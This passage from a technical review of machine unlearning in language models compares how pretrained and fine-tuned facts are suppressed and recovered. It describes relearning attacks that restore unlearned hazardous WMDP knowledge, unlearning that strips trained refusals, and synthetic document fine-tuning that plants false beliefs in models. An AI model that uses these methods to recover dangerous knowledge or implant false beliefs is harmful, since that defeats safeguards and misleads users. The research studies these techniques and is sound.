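Some of that difference may come from the set-up. Kawakami and colleagues specify LoRA for the runs on invented people but not for the runs on celebrities, and the choice of which weights to update can greatly affect the results. In one test, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when it updated only the language model, but to 71.1 when it also updated the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model.

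Unlearning fine-tuned facts can also damage general ability. After the researchers unlearned the 50 invented people in five successive groups of ten, the model had lost almost all of its general ability. The MMBench collapse with celebrities may therefore be partly due to the strength of the unlearning.

Neither study removed late knowledge cleanly. In the run that left the MMBench score at 71.1, accuracy on image questions about the invented people in the retain set fell from 70.0% to 14.8%. The fine-tuned facts look easy to remove if judged by a general test like MMBench, but the drop on the retain set suggests they are highly entangled with other facts from the same run.

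### Facts that the model already knew

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same facts. One was the pretrained model as Meta released it, and the other was a copy they had fine-tuned with LoRA on all the questions and answers in their benchmark. The benchmark, DUET (called DUAL in the conference version of the paper), has 28,600 questions built from Wikidata, a public database.

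They ranked the facts by popularity, using the number of Wikipedia links for the subject and the answer. The capital of Poland scores 2,435, for example, and the founder of the juice company Welch's scores 44. The main experiment unlearned either the most popular or the rarest 5% of facts about cities, and used 500 other city questions as the retain set. These are the ROUGE scores after two passes through the forget set at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵:

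| Facts and method | Forget set, pretrained | Forget set, fine-tuned | Retain set, pretrained | Retain set, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.935 | 0.871 | 0.990 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.206 | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| Popular, gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.220 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| Popular, NPO | 0.922 | 0.364 | 0.888 | 0.849 |
| Rare, before unlearning | 0.691 | 0.987 | 0.871 | 0.990 |
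| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.350 | 0.717 | 0.931 |
| Rare, gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.756 | 0.779 | 0.987 |
| Rare, NPO | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.790 | 0.944 |

On popular facts, gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score from 0.935 to 0.206 but raised the pretrained model's from 0.766 to 0.918. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as further training on familiar material for the pretrained model. But gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer, so it's strange for the score to rise. When the researchers had another language model judge the answers, the pretrained model's accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804. Unlearning probably changed how it phrased its answers in a way that raised its ROUGE score. The difference between the models is still large, because the fine-tuned model's judged accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.261.

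The difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models almost disappears on rare facts, where gradient ascent removed 37% of the pretrained model's judged accuracy and 34% of the fine-tuned model's. Gradient difference is an exception to the general pattern, since it left the fine-tuned model with a ROUGE score of 0.756, higher than the pretrained model's score before any unlearning.

The paper's summary reports that fine-tuning on the facts first gives 10 to 50% higher retention. This fits the results on rare facts, where the fine-tuned model's final retain score was 19 to 30% higher than the pretrained model's, but on popular facts it was 4 to 15% lower. Gradient ascent lowered the fine-tuned model's retain score by 0.256 points and the pretrained model's by only 0.007. The fine-tuned model also started with an advantage, because its training data included the retain questions.

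The pattern also depends on the model. On Google's Gemma 7B, gradient difference lowered the ROUGE score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.141 in the pretrained model, but only from 0.994 to 0.965 in the fine-tuned model. NPO produced the same reversal, so the fine-tuned facts were much harder to suppress under two of the three methods.

Borisiuk and colleagues also conclude that popular facts are harder to erase, but their figures don't support any fixed effect of popularity on how easily a fact is suppressed. In the pretrained Llama model, gradient ascent removed 12% of judged accuracy on popular facts and 37% on rare ones. In the fine-tuned Llama model, it removed 70% on popular facts and 34% on rare ones. A smaller test on a balanced mix of topics showed the same reversal. In the pretrained Gemma model, all three methods lowered the ROUGE score more on popular facts than on rare ones.

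DUET has a more basic limitation on the question of timing. It kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer fairly well before fine-tuning, so it tests what happens when a model sees early knowledge again late in training. The filter was designed to remove questions the model couldn't answer beforehand, which are the ones that would have tested late knowledge.

Fine-tuning presumably preserved most of what pretraining had stored, yet the popular facts became much easier to suppress in Llama. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model came to rely on a narrow response to one style of question, and unlearning then disrupted that response. If so, the pretrained knowledge might survive, but only a recovery test could show this.

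### Matched pairs of real and invented things

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison between early knowledge and facts that really were new. Its benchmark, GEMMU, pairs real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey. The researchers used LoRA fine-tuning to teach the invented sets to two models that handle images and text, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They then applied unlearning with the same settings to both halves of each pair and tracked the score on the forget set as a share of its starting value.

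With NPO, knowledge of the invented people and landmarks dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, knowledge of the invented ones still dropped faster, but the gap was smaller, partly because some methods suppressed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

These curves are the best evidence so far that late knowledge is easier to suppress. But they compare a face shown in a few fine-tuning images with a face that probably appeared in many photographs and articles. The curves also come from image questions, which a model can fail while keeping the underlying facts. For example, RMU lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about real things from 88.8% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on text questions naming the same things fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model could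 no longer connect the pictures with the facts it still had. If the link between an image and a name is the weakest part of newly taught knowledge, the steep curves may mostly show the loss of that link.

Using identical settings is another weakness. In Chew and colleagues' own comparison of methods, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The size of the gap between real and invented things could also depend on the settings.

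### A lower bound on collateral loss

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, Proposition 1, for why early knowledge should be harder to remove. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, and the target facts come entirely from Δ. Subtracting Δ removes the facts and restores θ₀ exactly, so the collateral loss measured against θ₀ is zero.

For a fact that is already in θ₀, no such return is possible, and unlearning has to move the weights somewhere new. Under certain assumptions, the proposition then gives

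collateral loss ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

The scores here can be average log probabilities of the correct answers, on the target facts and on held-out knowledge that the model should keep. The last column gives values for a made-up example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | how far the target score must fall | 2 |
| K | the most the target score can change per unit of distance that the weights move | 4 |
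| μ | the strength of a penalty on the held-out score, which grows with the square of the distance | 0.8 |
| ε₀ | the fastest rate at which a small move could improve the held-out score | 0.1 |

Lowering an answer's log probability by 2 takes its probability from 0.9 to about 0.12. Since the target score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the weights must move at least γ/K = 0.5. A move of length d lowers the held-out score by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d. With d = 0.5, this minimum is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, or a fall of about 5% in the probability of a typical held-out answer. Doubling γ to 4 raises the minimum fall in the held-out score to 0.30, six times as much.

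The bound is positive only when ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K), which is 0.2 in the example. At 0.2 the bound is zero, and above that it is negative and rules nothing out, because the small improvements available nearby could offset the damage. The bound is therefore most informative when the model must forget a lot and has little left to gain on the held-out knowledge.

### Testing the assumptions

The two halves of the proposition use different baselines. For fine-tuned knowledge, collateral loss is measured against the old weights, θ₀, so losing anything else that fine-tuning taught doesn't count. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 200 authors and later wants to remove 20, going back to θ₀ removes the other 180 as well, but the proposition still counts the loss as zero. Early knowledge can be treated the same way. A checkpoint from before the model first saw a fact doesn't contain that fact,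 and the collateral loss from returning to it is also zero if measured against that checkpoint, even if this discards trillions of tokens of training.

Reverting to weights saved before the model learned a fact also removes everything else it learned along with the fact or after it. For a fact from a short fine-tuning run, this may be very little, which makes late knowledge easier to remove this way. But reverting requires having the old weights, and we learn little from it about how the model stores the fact.

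The bound for early knowledge depends mainly on the penalty μ. The penalty has to apply to every change to the weights within the region considered, so the least harmful direction determines its value. Large networks have many directions in which the weights can move with almost no effect on predictions. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) make this point in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* about models with more parameters than their data can determine. In the example, the bound disappears once μ falls to 0.4. Chew and colleagues call the assumption about μ strong, and they use it to express the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. The proposition derives what follows from entanglement, but it doesn't show that early facts are more entangled than late ones.

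The small ε₀ assumes that the pretrained model is already close to its best on the held-out knowledge. GEMMU's results cast some doubt on this. SCRUB, one of the tested methods, pushes the model's predictions away from a frozen copy's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. With Qwen3-VL, it lowered the average score on unseen questions about the forget set from 73 to 16 and raised the average for the retain set from 71 to 75. Gradient difference also raised LLaVA's average retain score while suppressing the forget set, although accuracy on multiple-choice image questions fell from 72% to 48%.

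This shows that suppressing pretrained knowledge doesn't always lower the measured score on a retain set. If a method also trains on that set, it can gain more there than it loses. This doesn't disprove the proposition, which concerns small changes and smooth scores, and the model may have lost knowledge that the benchmark doesn't test.

### Finding the old weights without having them

Most unlearning methods work from only the finished model and some examples. To reverse a late change, they would have to recover the earlier weights without a copy of them.

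In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning methods can reverse the effects of further training. They took Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people, and continued its pretraining on passages containing false statements about those people. In the most damaging version, accuracy fell to 44.5%. They then gave each unlearning method the false passages and some ordinary web text, but none of the correct answers. A method that reversed the change would bring the old answers back.

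NPO raised accuracy to 63.9%, very close to the original. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38.0%, and a method based on KL divergence left it almost unchanged at 44.7%. Gradient ascent made the model drop the false answers, but the model usually replaced them with other wrong ones. Lowering the probability of one answer doesn't determine which answer should replace it. In a slightly milder version of the test, gradient ascent restored 21% of the lost correct answers, compared with 73% for NPO.

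The set-up made recovery easier than usual because the researchers confined both the damage and the unlearning to the same kind of LoRA corrections. They also tried less orderly damage, replacing common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, ran the test again on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, where NPO did much worse. It raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 48.5%, against 64.8% for the undamaged model. They compared it with a method that uses an old checkpoint, C. The method trains C on the forget set to get C′, and subtracts the resulting change from the finished model:

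new weights = current weights − α × (C′ − C)

The coefficient α sets the size of the correction. With a checkpoint from just before the damage, the correction brought accuracy back to 64.0%. On OLMo 2 7B, where accuracy had fallen from 49.8% to 37.6%, it raised accuracy to 47.8%. A checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still gave 45.7%, while NPO lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%. Old weights clearly help, and methods without them can't be relied on to reverse a late change.

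Yu and colleagues proved that methods that use only the forget set face a general obstacle. They compared two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each step of gradient ascent on the forget set multiplies the difference between the models' weights by a fixed matrix, and the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. If that part grows by 10% per step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore can't both end up close to a model that never saw the forget set. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use a retain set.

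The researchers also tested the effect of order in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same four fine-tuning stages, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and the researchers tried that stage in each of the four positions. They then used unlearning methods to suppress the refusals. In Llama 8B, gradient ascent lowered the refusals' average log probability by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first and by only 2.9 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, suppression was slowest when the refusal stage had come last.

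This result is the opposite of what the claim about late knowledge predicts. A likely reason is that the model assigns the highest probabilities to what it has just learned. Gradient ascent pushes on an answer's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. An answer at 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that one at 0.5 gets. The experiment tests a habit of refusing and compares only fine-tuning stages, so it doesn't show how fine-tuned facts compare with pretrained ones. But it varies timing while keeping the data the same, unlike the comparisons between invented people and celebrities.

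### Benchmarks that teach facts in order to remove them

Many tests of unlearning use late knowledge because researchers can control it more easily. In the best known, TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions about 200 invented authors, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and check whether it still knows the rest. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues survey also teach the model the facts it must later forget.

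With this design, the researcher knows exactly what the fine-tuning data contained, and can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set to see how the model would behave after perfect unlearning. Doing the same for a fact from pretraining would mean repeating the pretraining. But *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that the extra fine-tuning changes the model's existing knowledge.

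Chew and colleagues argue that such benchmarks make unlearning look more effective than it is, because a method may succeed by reversing a small recent change. The PULSE results and the GEMMU curves both suggest that success at unlearning facts about invented people may not carry over to real people. This matters for removing hazardous or private information, which a model may well have learned in pretraining.

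TOFU is a little harder than this criticism suggests. The model learns about the authors in the retain set during the same fine-tuning, so a method that restored the old weights would lose that knowledge too and fail the test. The forget set also comes at the end of training, which was the hardest position in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

A method can also do well on TOFU's usual measures without undoing what the model learned. When Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues applied RMU to OLMo 2 7B, the model avoided the correct answer on 92% of questions about the forgotten authors and kept 94% of its answers about the others. But only 8% of its answers resembled those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, because it often refused to answer. NPO reached 30% and the checkpoint method 42%. None of these methods brought the model close to one never trained on the forget set, even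 though the knowledge was recent and the change was small.

The ranking of methods can change when they are tested on pretrained knowledge. MANU, which removes selected neurons, beat gradient difference on an earlier benchmark of invented people. On GEMMU's real-world facts, gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, while MANU came sixth and fifth. But GEMMU also tunes each method separately and tests it on unseen examples, and these differences may have changed the ranking, rather than the source of the knowledge.

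Tests on real-world knowledge and on TOFU sometimes agree. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports a method that removed both real-world knowledge and facts about TOFU authors from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Benchmarks like TOFU are useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, but a method intended for pretrained knowledge should also be tested on it. The retain set for that test should include facts closely related to the target.

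## Whether suppressed knowledge can be recovered

A low score on the forget set shows that a model has stopped giving the answers, but the facts may still be in its weights. Recall can also collapse and return when nobody is trying to remove knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a pretrained model that was fine-tuned on new facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed while it could still recall almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined again. Anyone who tested the model at its low point would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had erased the older facts. But when the new facts were about real entities, recall of the older ones never recovered.

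Deeb and Roger retrained models after unlearning to test whether facts had been erased or only hidden. The models almost completely recovered facts learned in pretraining, but two of the three unlearning methods seem to have erased facts learned in fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence that late knowledge is shallower, but it rests on a single set of fine-tuned facts.

### Measuring what remains

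Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the answer, meaning that knowing the weights does not reduce uncertainty about the answer at all. This definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for billions of weights, but a model's accuracy sets a minimum. On a question with four equally likely options, the answer is worth 2 bits. If a model picks the right option with probability p (25% or more), a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

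information ≥ 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/3)

At 90% accuracy, the weights must hold at least 1.37 bits about each answer. At 25%, the accuracy of guessing, the minimum is zero.

To recover any remaining information, Deeb and Roger retrained each unlearned model on one part of the forget set, T, and tested it on the rest, V. They used five groups of 157 questions, four for T and one for V, and chose facts that don't help in guessing one another. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, because an unlearning method should remove a fact whatever its format.

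Suppose the forget set is the opening years of 200 lighthouses, with 160 in T and 40 in V. After unlearning, the model gets 11 of the 40 in V right. After retraining on the 160 in T, it gets 33 right, or 82.5%. The original model, given the same retraining, gets 36 right, or 90%. The recovery rate is the ratio of these two accuracies, 82.5/90, or about 92%.

Even if the knowledge were completely removed, the recovery rate in this example would still be 28%, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 10 of the 40 questions right.

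### Pretrained facts returned and birthdays did not

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three of their four forget sets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a broad exam in 57 subjects), and questions on hazardous topics from WMDP, with near-duplicates removed. The fourth was their set of random birthdays, which they had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They compared gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on random incorrect answers, using a false statement for each wrong option.

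For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three methods. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Retraining still recovered the historical dates after RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% with both gradient difference and random incorrect answers. As a control, the researchers retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, which confirms that T reveals very little about V. If the fine-tuned model gets nearly every birthday right, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods left almost nothing that the test could find.

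With RMU, however, the recovery rate for birthdays was still high. RMU hid the same kind of late-learned fact that two other methods apparently erased, so being learned late did not guarantee erasure.

Random birthdays are probably not too isolated for retraining on some of them to bring back the rest. The exact years of historical events are also nearly independent of one another, and retraining recovered them. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the facts in place but hid them. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can detect hidden birthdays.

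An earlier version of the study found the opposite, that the birthdays did come back after unlearning. Its dataset accidentally included a few names that appeared more than once with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them with unique names, and the result changed. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates should matter so much. Deeb and Roger note that they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, and they leave it to later work to establish how easily such facts can be removed.

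### Why unlearning might erase late facts

On the corrected data, gradient difference erased late knowledge but only hid early knowledge. The argument from small weight changes doesn't predict this, because it implies that suppressed facts should be recoverable whether the model learned them early or late.

A likely explanation, which Chew and colleagues also suggest, is that unlearning a fine-tuned fact can reverse the change that stored it, so retraining has nothing left to recover. Jain and colleagues had observed that the changes made by fine-tuning can be superficial. Far more training has shaped a model's knowledge of a historical date, and unlearning may just add a change that blocks access to it.

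This explanation need not involve timing. The researchers wrote the birthday data themselves, so they could unlearn sentences very close to those that taught the facts. People unlearning a historical date don't work from all the pages that taught it. A fact that appeared in one fixed wording during pretraining might be as easy to cancel as the birthdays were.

### Models that never learned the material

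A control like the 31.2% model is much more expensive for pretrained knowledge, because someone has to train a model from scratch without the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Their strict filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. A looser filter sent those documents to a small classifier, which decided what to remove.

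The researchers tested what the models knew with questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each possible answer separately, without showing the model the options. These are the accuracies, along with an average over four general benchmarks:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | With options | Without options | General |
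|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models did about as well as guessing on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered topics to see how much of the missing knowledge they would learn. The models showed substantial resistance to learning it throughout 10,000 steps of training on about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

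This later training contains the missing material, so it measures how hard the knowledge is to teach. A second test, training on ordinary Wikipedia text, comes closer to measuring recovery. For comparison, the researchers had suppressed the unfiltered model's knowledge with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's activations on chosen topics. The Wikipedia training quickly undid this suppression, so the pretrained knowledge was again only hidden. It did not improve the scores of the filtered models, which had no such knowledge to recover.

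The difficulty of adding knowledge late may be due to the amount of data rather than the timing. The strict filter removed roughly 35 million documents from pretraining, although many had little to do with the target topic. The later fine-tuning made two passes over about 24,000 papers. A model given so few papers early in pretraining might not have learned much from them either.

We also can't tell from the variants which phase matters more. All four remove material from both pretraining and midtraining, and differ only in how strictly. Changing the strictness in one phase moved the scores by a few points at most, which is small compared with the effect of filtering at all. A much more direct test of timing would compare a model filtered only in pretraining with one filtered only in midtraining, since the first would be trained on the material only late and the second only early. O'Brien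 and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the end of pretraining, so another group could run this experiment without repeating pretraining, the most expensive part.

### Replications with fine-tuned facts

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran the retraining test on both the birthdays and the historical dates. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B got 99.3% of the birthdays and 63.2% of the dates right. These are its accuracies afterwards, with the researchers' own method, KUnBR, in the last row:

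| Method | Birthdays, unlearned | Birthdays, retrained | Dates, unlearned | Dates, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% | 25.9% | 50.6% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| Random incorrect answers | 61.7% | 73.8% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| NPO | 71.3% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 67.7% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% | 36.0% |

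This only appears to contradict Deeb and Roger. Accuracy on the birthdays ended up at 80.2% with gradient difference and 73.8% with random incorrect answers, but these methods had suppressed the birthdays only weakly. Gradient difference lowered accuracy by 34.4 points, and retraining restored 15.3 of them, or 44%. Retraining restored 32% of the lost accuracy for random incorrect answers and 25% for NPO. With the same three methods, accuracy on the historical dates rose above its original level after retraining.

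Gradient ascent is an exception. It pushed accuracy on the birthdays below chance, and retraining then restored 84% of what was lost, compared with 66% for the dates. If Guo and colleagues used the version of the dataset with duplicate names, that could explain the disagreement, because those birthdays were also recovered in Deeb and Roger's first experiments.

The results for Zephyr 7B, another open model, are closer to Deeb and Roger's. The model initially got 96.1% of the birthdays right. After unlearning with gradient difference, RMU, random incorrect answers or NPO, retraining restored only 15 to 22% of the lost accuracy. Retraining again fully restored accuracy on the historical dates. This second study therefore also found a gap between early and late facts, though it was smaller and less consistent.

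In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) partly recovered late-learned facts that a model had unlearned. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They made the model unlearn some of these authors and then fine-tuned it on the others, which should teach it nothing about the forgotten ones. They scored how readily the model reproduced the forgotten answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.105 to 0.412 after unlearning with RMU, from 0.086 to 0.284 after gradient ascent, and from 0.126 to 0.215 after NPO. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors stayed at about 0.06.

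### The wording of the retraining data

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, also brought back facts about TOFU authors, and found that whether the facts returned depended largely on the wording of the retraining questions. They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned about all 200 authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions asking for different authors' full names, in almost the same words as the test questions.

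Retraining on similarly worded questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the names than retraining on the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered nothing, while the questions about different authors restored forgotten names within a few updates. After SCRUB, a method that had suppressed the names especially quickly, these questions could restore them completely.

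To measure the similarity of two questions, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer question, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if the longer question has 100 characters and 40 edits are needed, the similarity is 0.6. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the full-name questions about other authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

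Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by separating the stock phrases in an answer from the name. Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrases much more than on the name. Retraining on similarly worded questions restored the phrases, and the name came back with them. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose evenly on the phrases and the name. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the same retraining recovered no names.

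Varied wording may well be necessary to erase a fact, but it can't account for the gap between early and late facts in Deeb and Roger's study. They made the model unlearn each birthday in several wordings, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and "In 1965, Aidan Li was born", and the birthdays were not recovered. They paraphrased the historical dates in the same way, yet those were recovered.

### Methods that resist recovery

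Some more recent unlearning methods seem to keep early facts from returning, which suggests that unlearning can reach knowledge stored in pretraining. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how unlearning changes the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the activations into components, ordered by how much each one varies across the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation and most of the change made by unlearning. Retraining often reversed over 90% of the change in these components, but much less in the minor ones.

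Their simplified mathematical model gives

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × n)

where σ² is the variance of a component, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² × n is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

After knowledge is erased from a model, even unrelated training can push the weights back toward their earlier values. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports this in a small network built to represent logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on others moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction to the erasure.

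Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, and added an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The original model got 68.4% of the historical dates right. After ordinary RMU and retraining, accuracy returned to 64.3%, but with both additions it reached only 33.7%. When they applied the additions to a different method, which disrupts the output of the feed-forward blocks, accuracy after retraining was 30.9%, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 63.8%. So pretrained facts can resist retraining about as well as the birthdays did, and the 88% recovery rate reflects the methods of 2024 more than the nature of early knowledge.

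Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at which weights an unlearning method changes. They compare how active a weight's input is on forget-set text, a, and on retain-set text, b. A weight w matters to the forget set in proportion to F = |w| × a/b, and to the retain set in proportion to R = |w| × b/a. If w is 0.5, a is 4 and b is 1, then F is 2 and R is 0.125. Writing D for the squared change in each weight, they calculate

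score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights. Changes to weights with a high F should last, because the training update to a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. Retraining on text that leaves the input inactive therefore can't move the weight back.

Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten TOFU material returned, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation for the total distance the weights had moved was −0.36. Without the models made by the researchers' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so distance is a poor guide to whether a model's knowledge will return. The retraining data in this comparison included some of the forgotten answers, so the results reflect relearning as well as recovery. The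 score mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from those that change nearly all of them, and is much less useful for ranking methods of the second kind.

Pruning, which sets the selected weights to zero, also worked on pretrained knowledge. It lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy did not recover after retraining on other data (41.7%). After RMU, retraining had raised accuracy from 47.9% back to 55.2%. But pruning also reduced the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, so some of the lasting effect may come from general damage to the model.

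Guo and colleagues tested early and late facts with the same unlearning method, KUnBR, so their results can be used to check whether the gap between the two survives better unlearning. KUnBR finds the groups of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set, puts them back into a copy of the original model, and unlearns them again there. When accuracy is measured above the 25% expected from guessing, the gap nearly disappeared in Llama 3 8B, which kept about 25% of its original accuracy on the birthdays after retraining and 29% on the dates. The gap reversed in Zephyr 7B, which kept 31% on the birthdays and 11% on the dates.

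These low scores may mean that newer methods are better at erasing early knowledge, or that they are better at hiding it from this test. Deeb and Roger warn that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts wouldn't reveal the others.

### Traces left by ordinary forgetting

Facts can also leave a trace after a model has forgotten them through unrelated training. A common test is to teach the fact again and count the steps the model needs to relearn it, but Deeb and Roger point out that the count means little without a baseline. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides a baseline for late knowledge. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on invented facts and gave control models the same names and answers without ever connecting them. Zhou then trained all the models on about 3,000 other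 facts.

When Zhou retaught the original facts, the models that had learned them before improved faster than the controls, needing about 18% fewer updates than for facts they had never seen. A third group, which had first learned a wrong answer to each question, gained no advantage over the controls, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the faster relearning. The models that relearned the facts had only partly forgotten them, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what they still knew. Knowledge learned late in training can therefore leave a small but lasting trace.

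Early knowledge that is only hidden at first can apparently be lost too, if enough further training follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a small network learned a set of layered rules in pretraining, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of them. Shortly afterwards, the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them. The longer fine-tuning continued, the longer relearning took, until the head start was gone.

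## Whether facts taught late are believed and used

A model can keep a fact through further training, and even recover it after unlearning, yet be able only to recite it. The idea that late knowledge is shallow seems most convincing here, because a model that learned the Velmora date from fifty copies of one sentence may never use it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to models that had finished all their other training, then tested whether the models used and defended those facts. They did for most of the facts, but not for those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

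### Tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. "Belief" here means only that the model acts as if the fact were true. They test how well the belief generalizes, how robust it is, and how closely it resembles genuine knowledge inside the model.

One of the false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The generality tests never mention this claim. A downstream task might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, to see which temperature it uses. A question about causal implications might concern heat safety in commercial bakeries. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from several guesses. The model might estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they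 run.

In the robustness tests, the researchers warn the model that its latest training contained something false and tell it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also ask it to find the error in a passage that recommends 450°F, and they have another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

For the internal tests, they train linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, and check on which side the implanted fact falls.

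### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The most successful way of teaching the facts was synthetic document fine-tuning, which imitates pretraining on a small scale:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description can settle awkward side questions, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.
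2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of ideas for each type and writes the documents.
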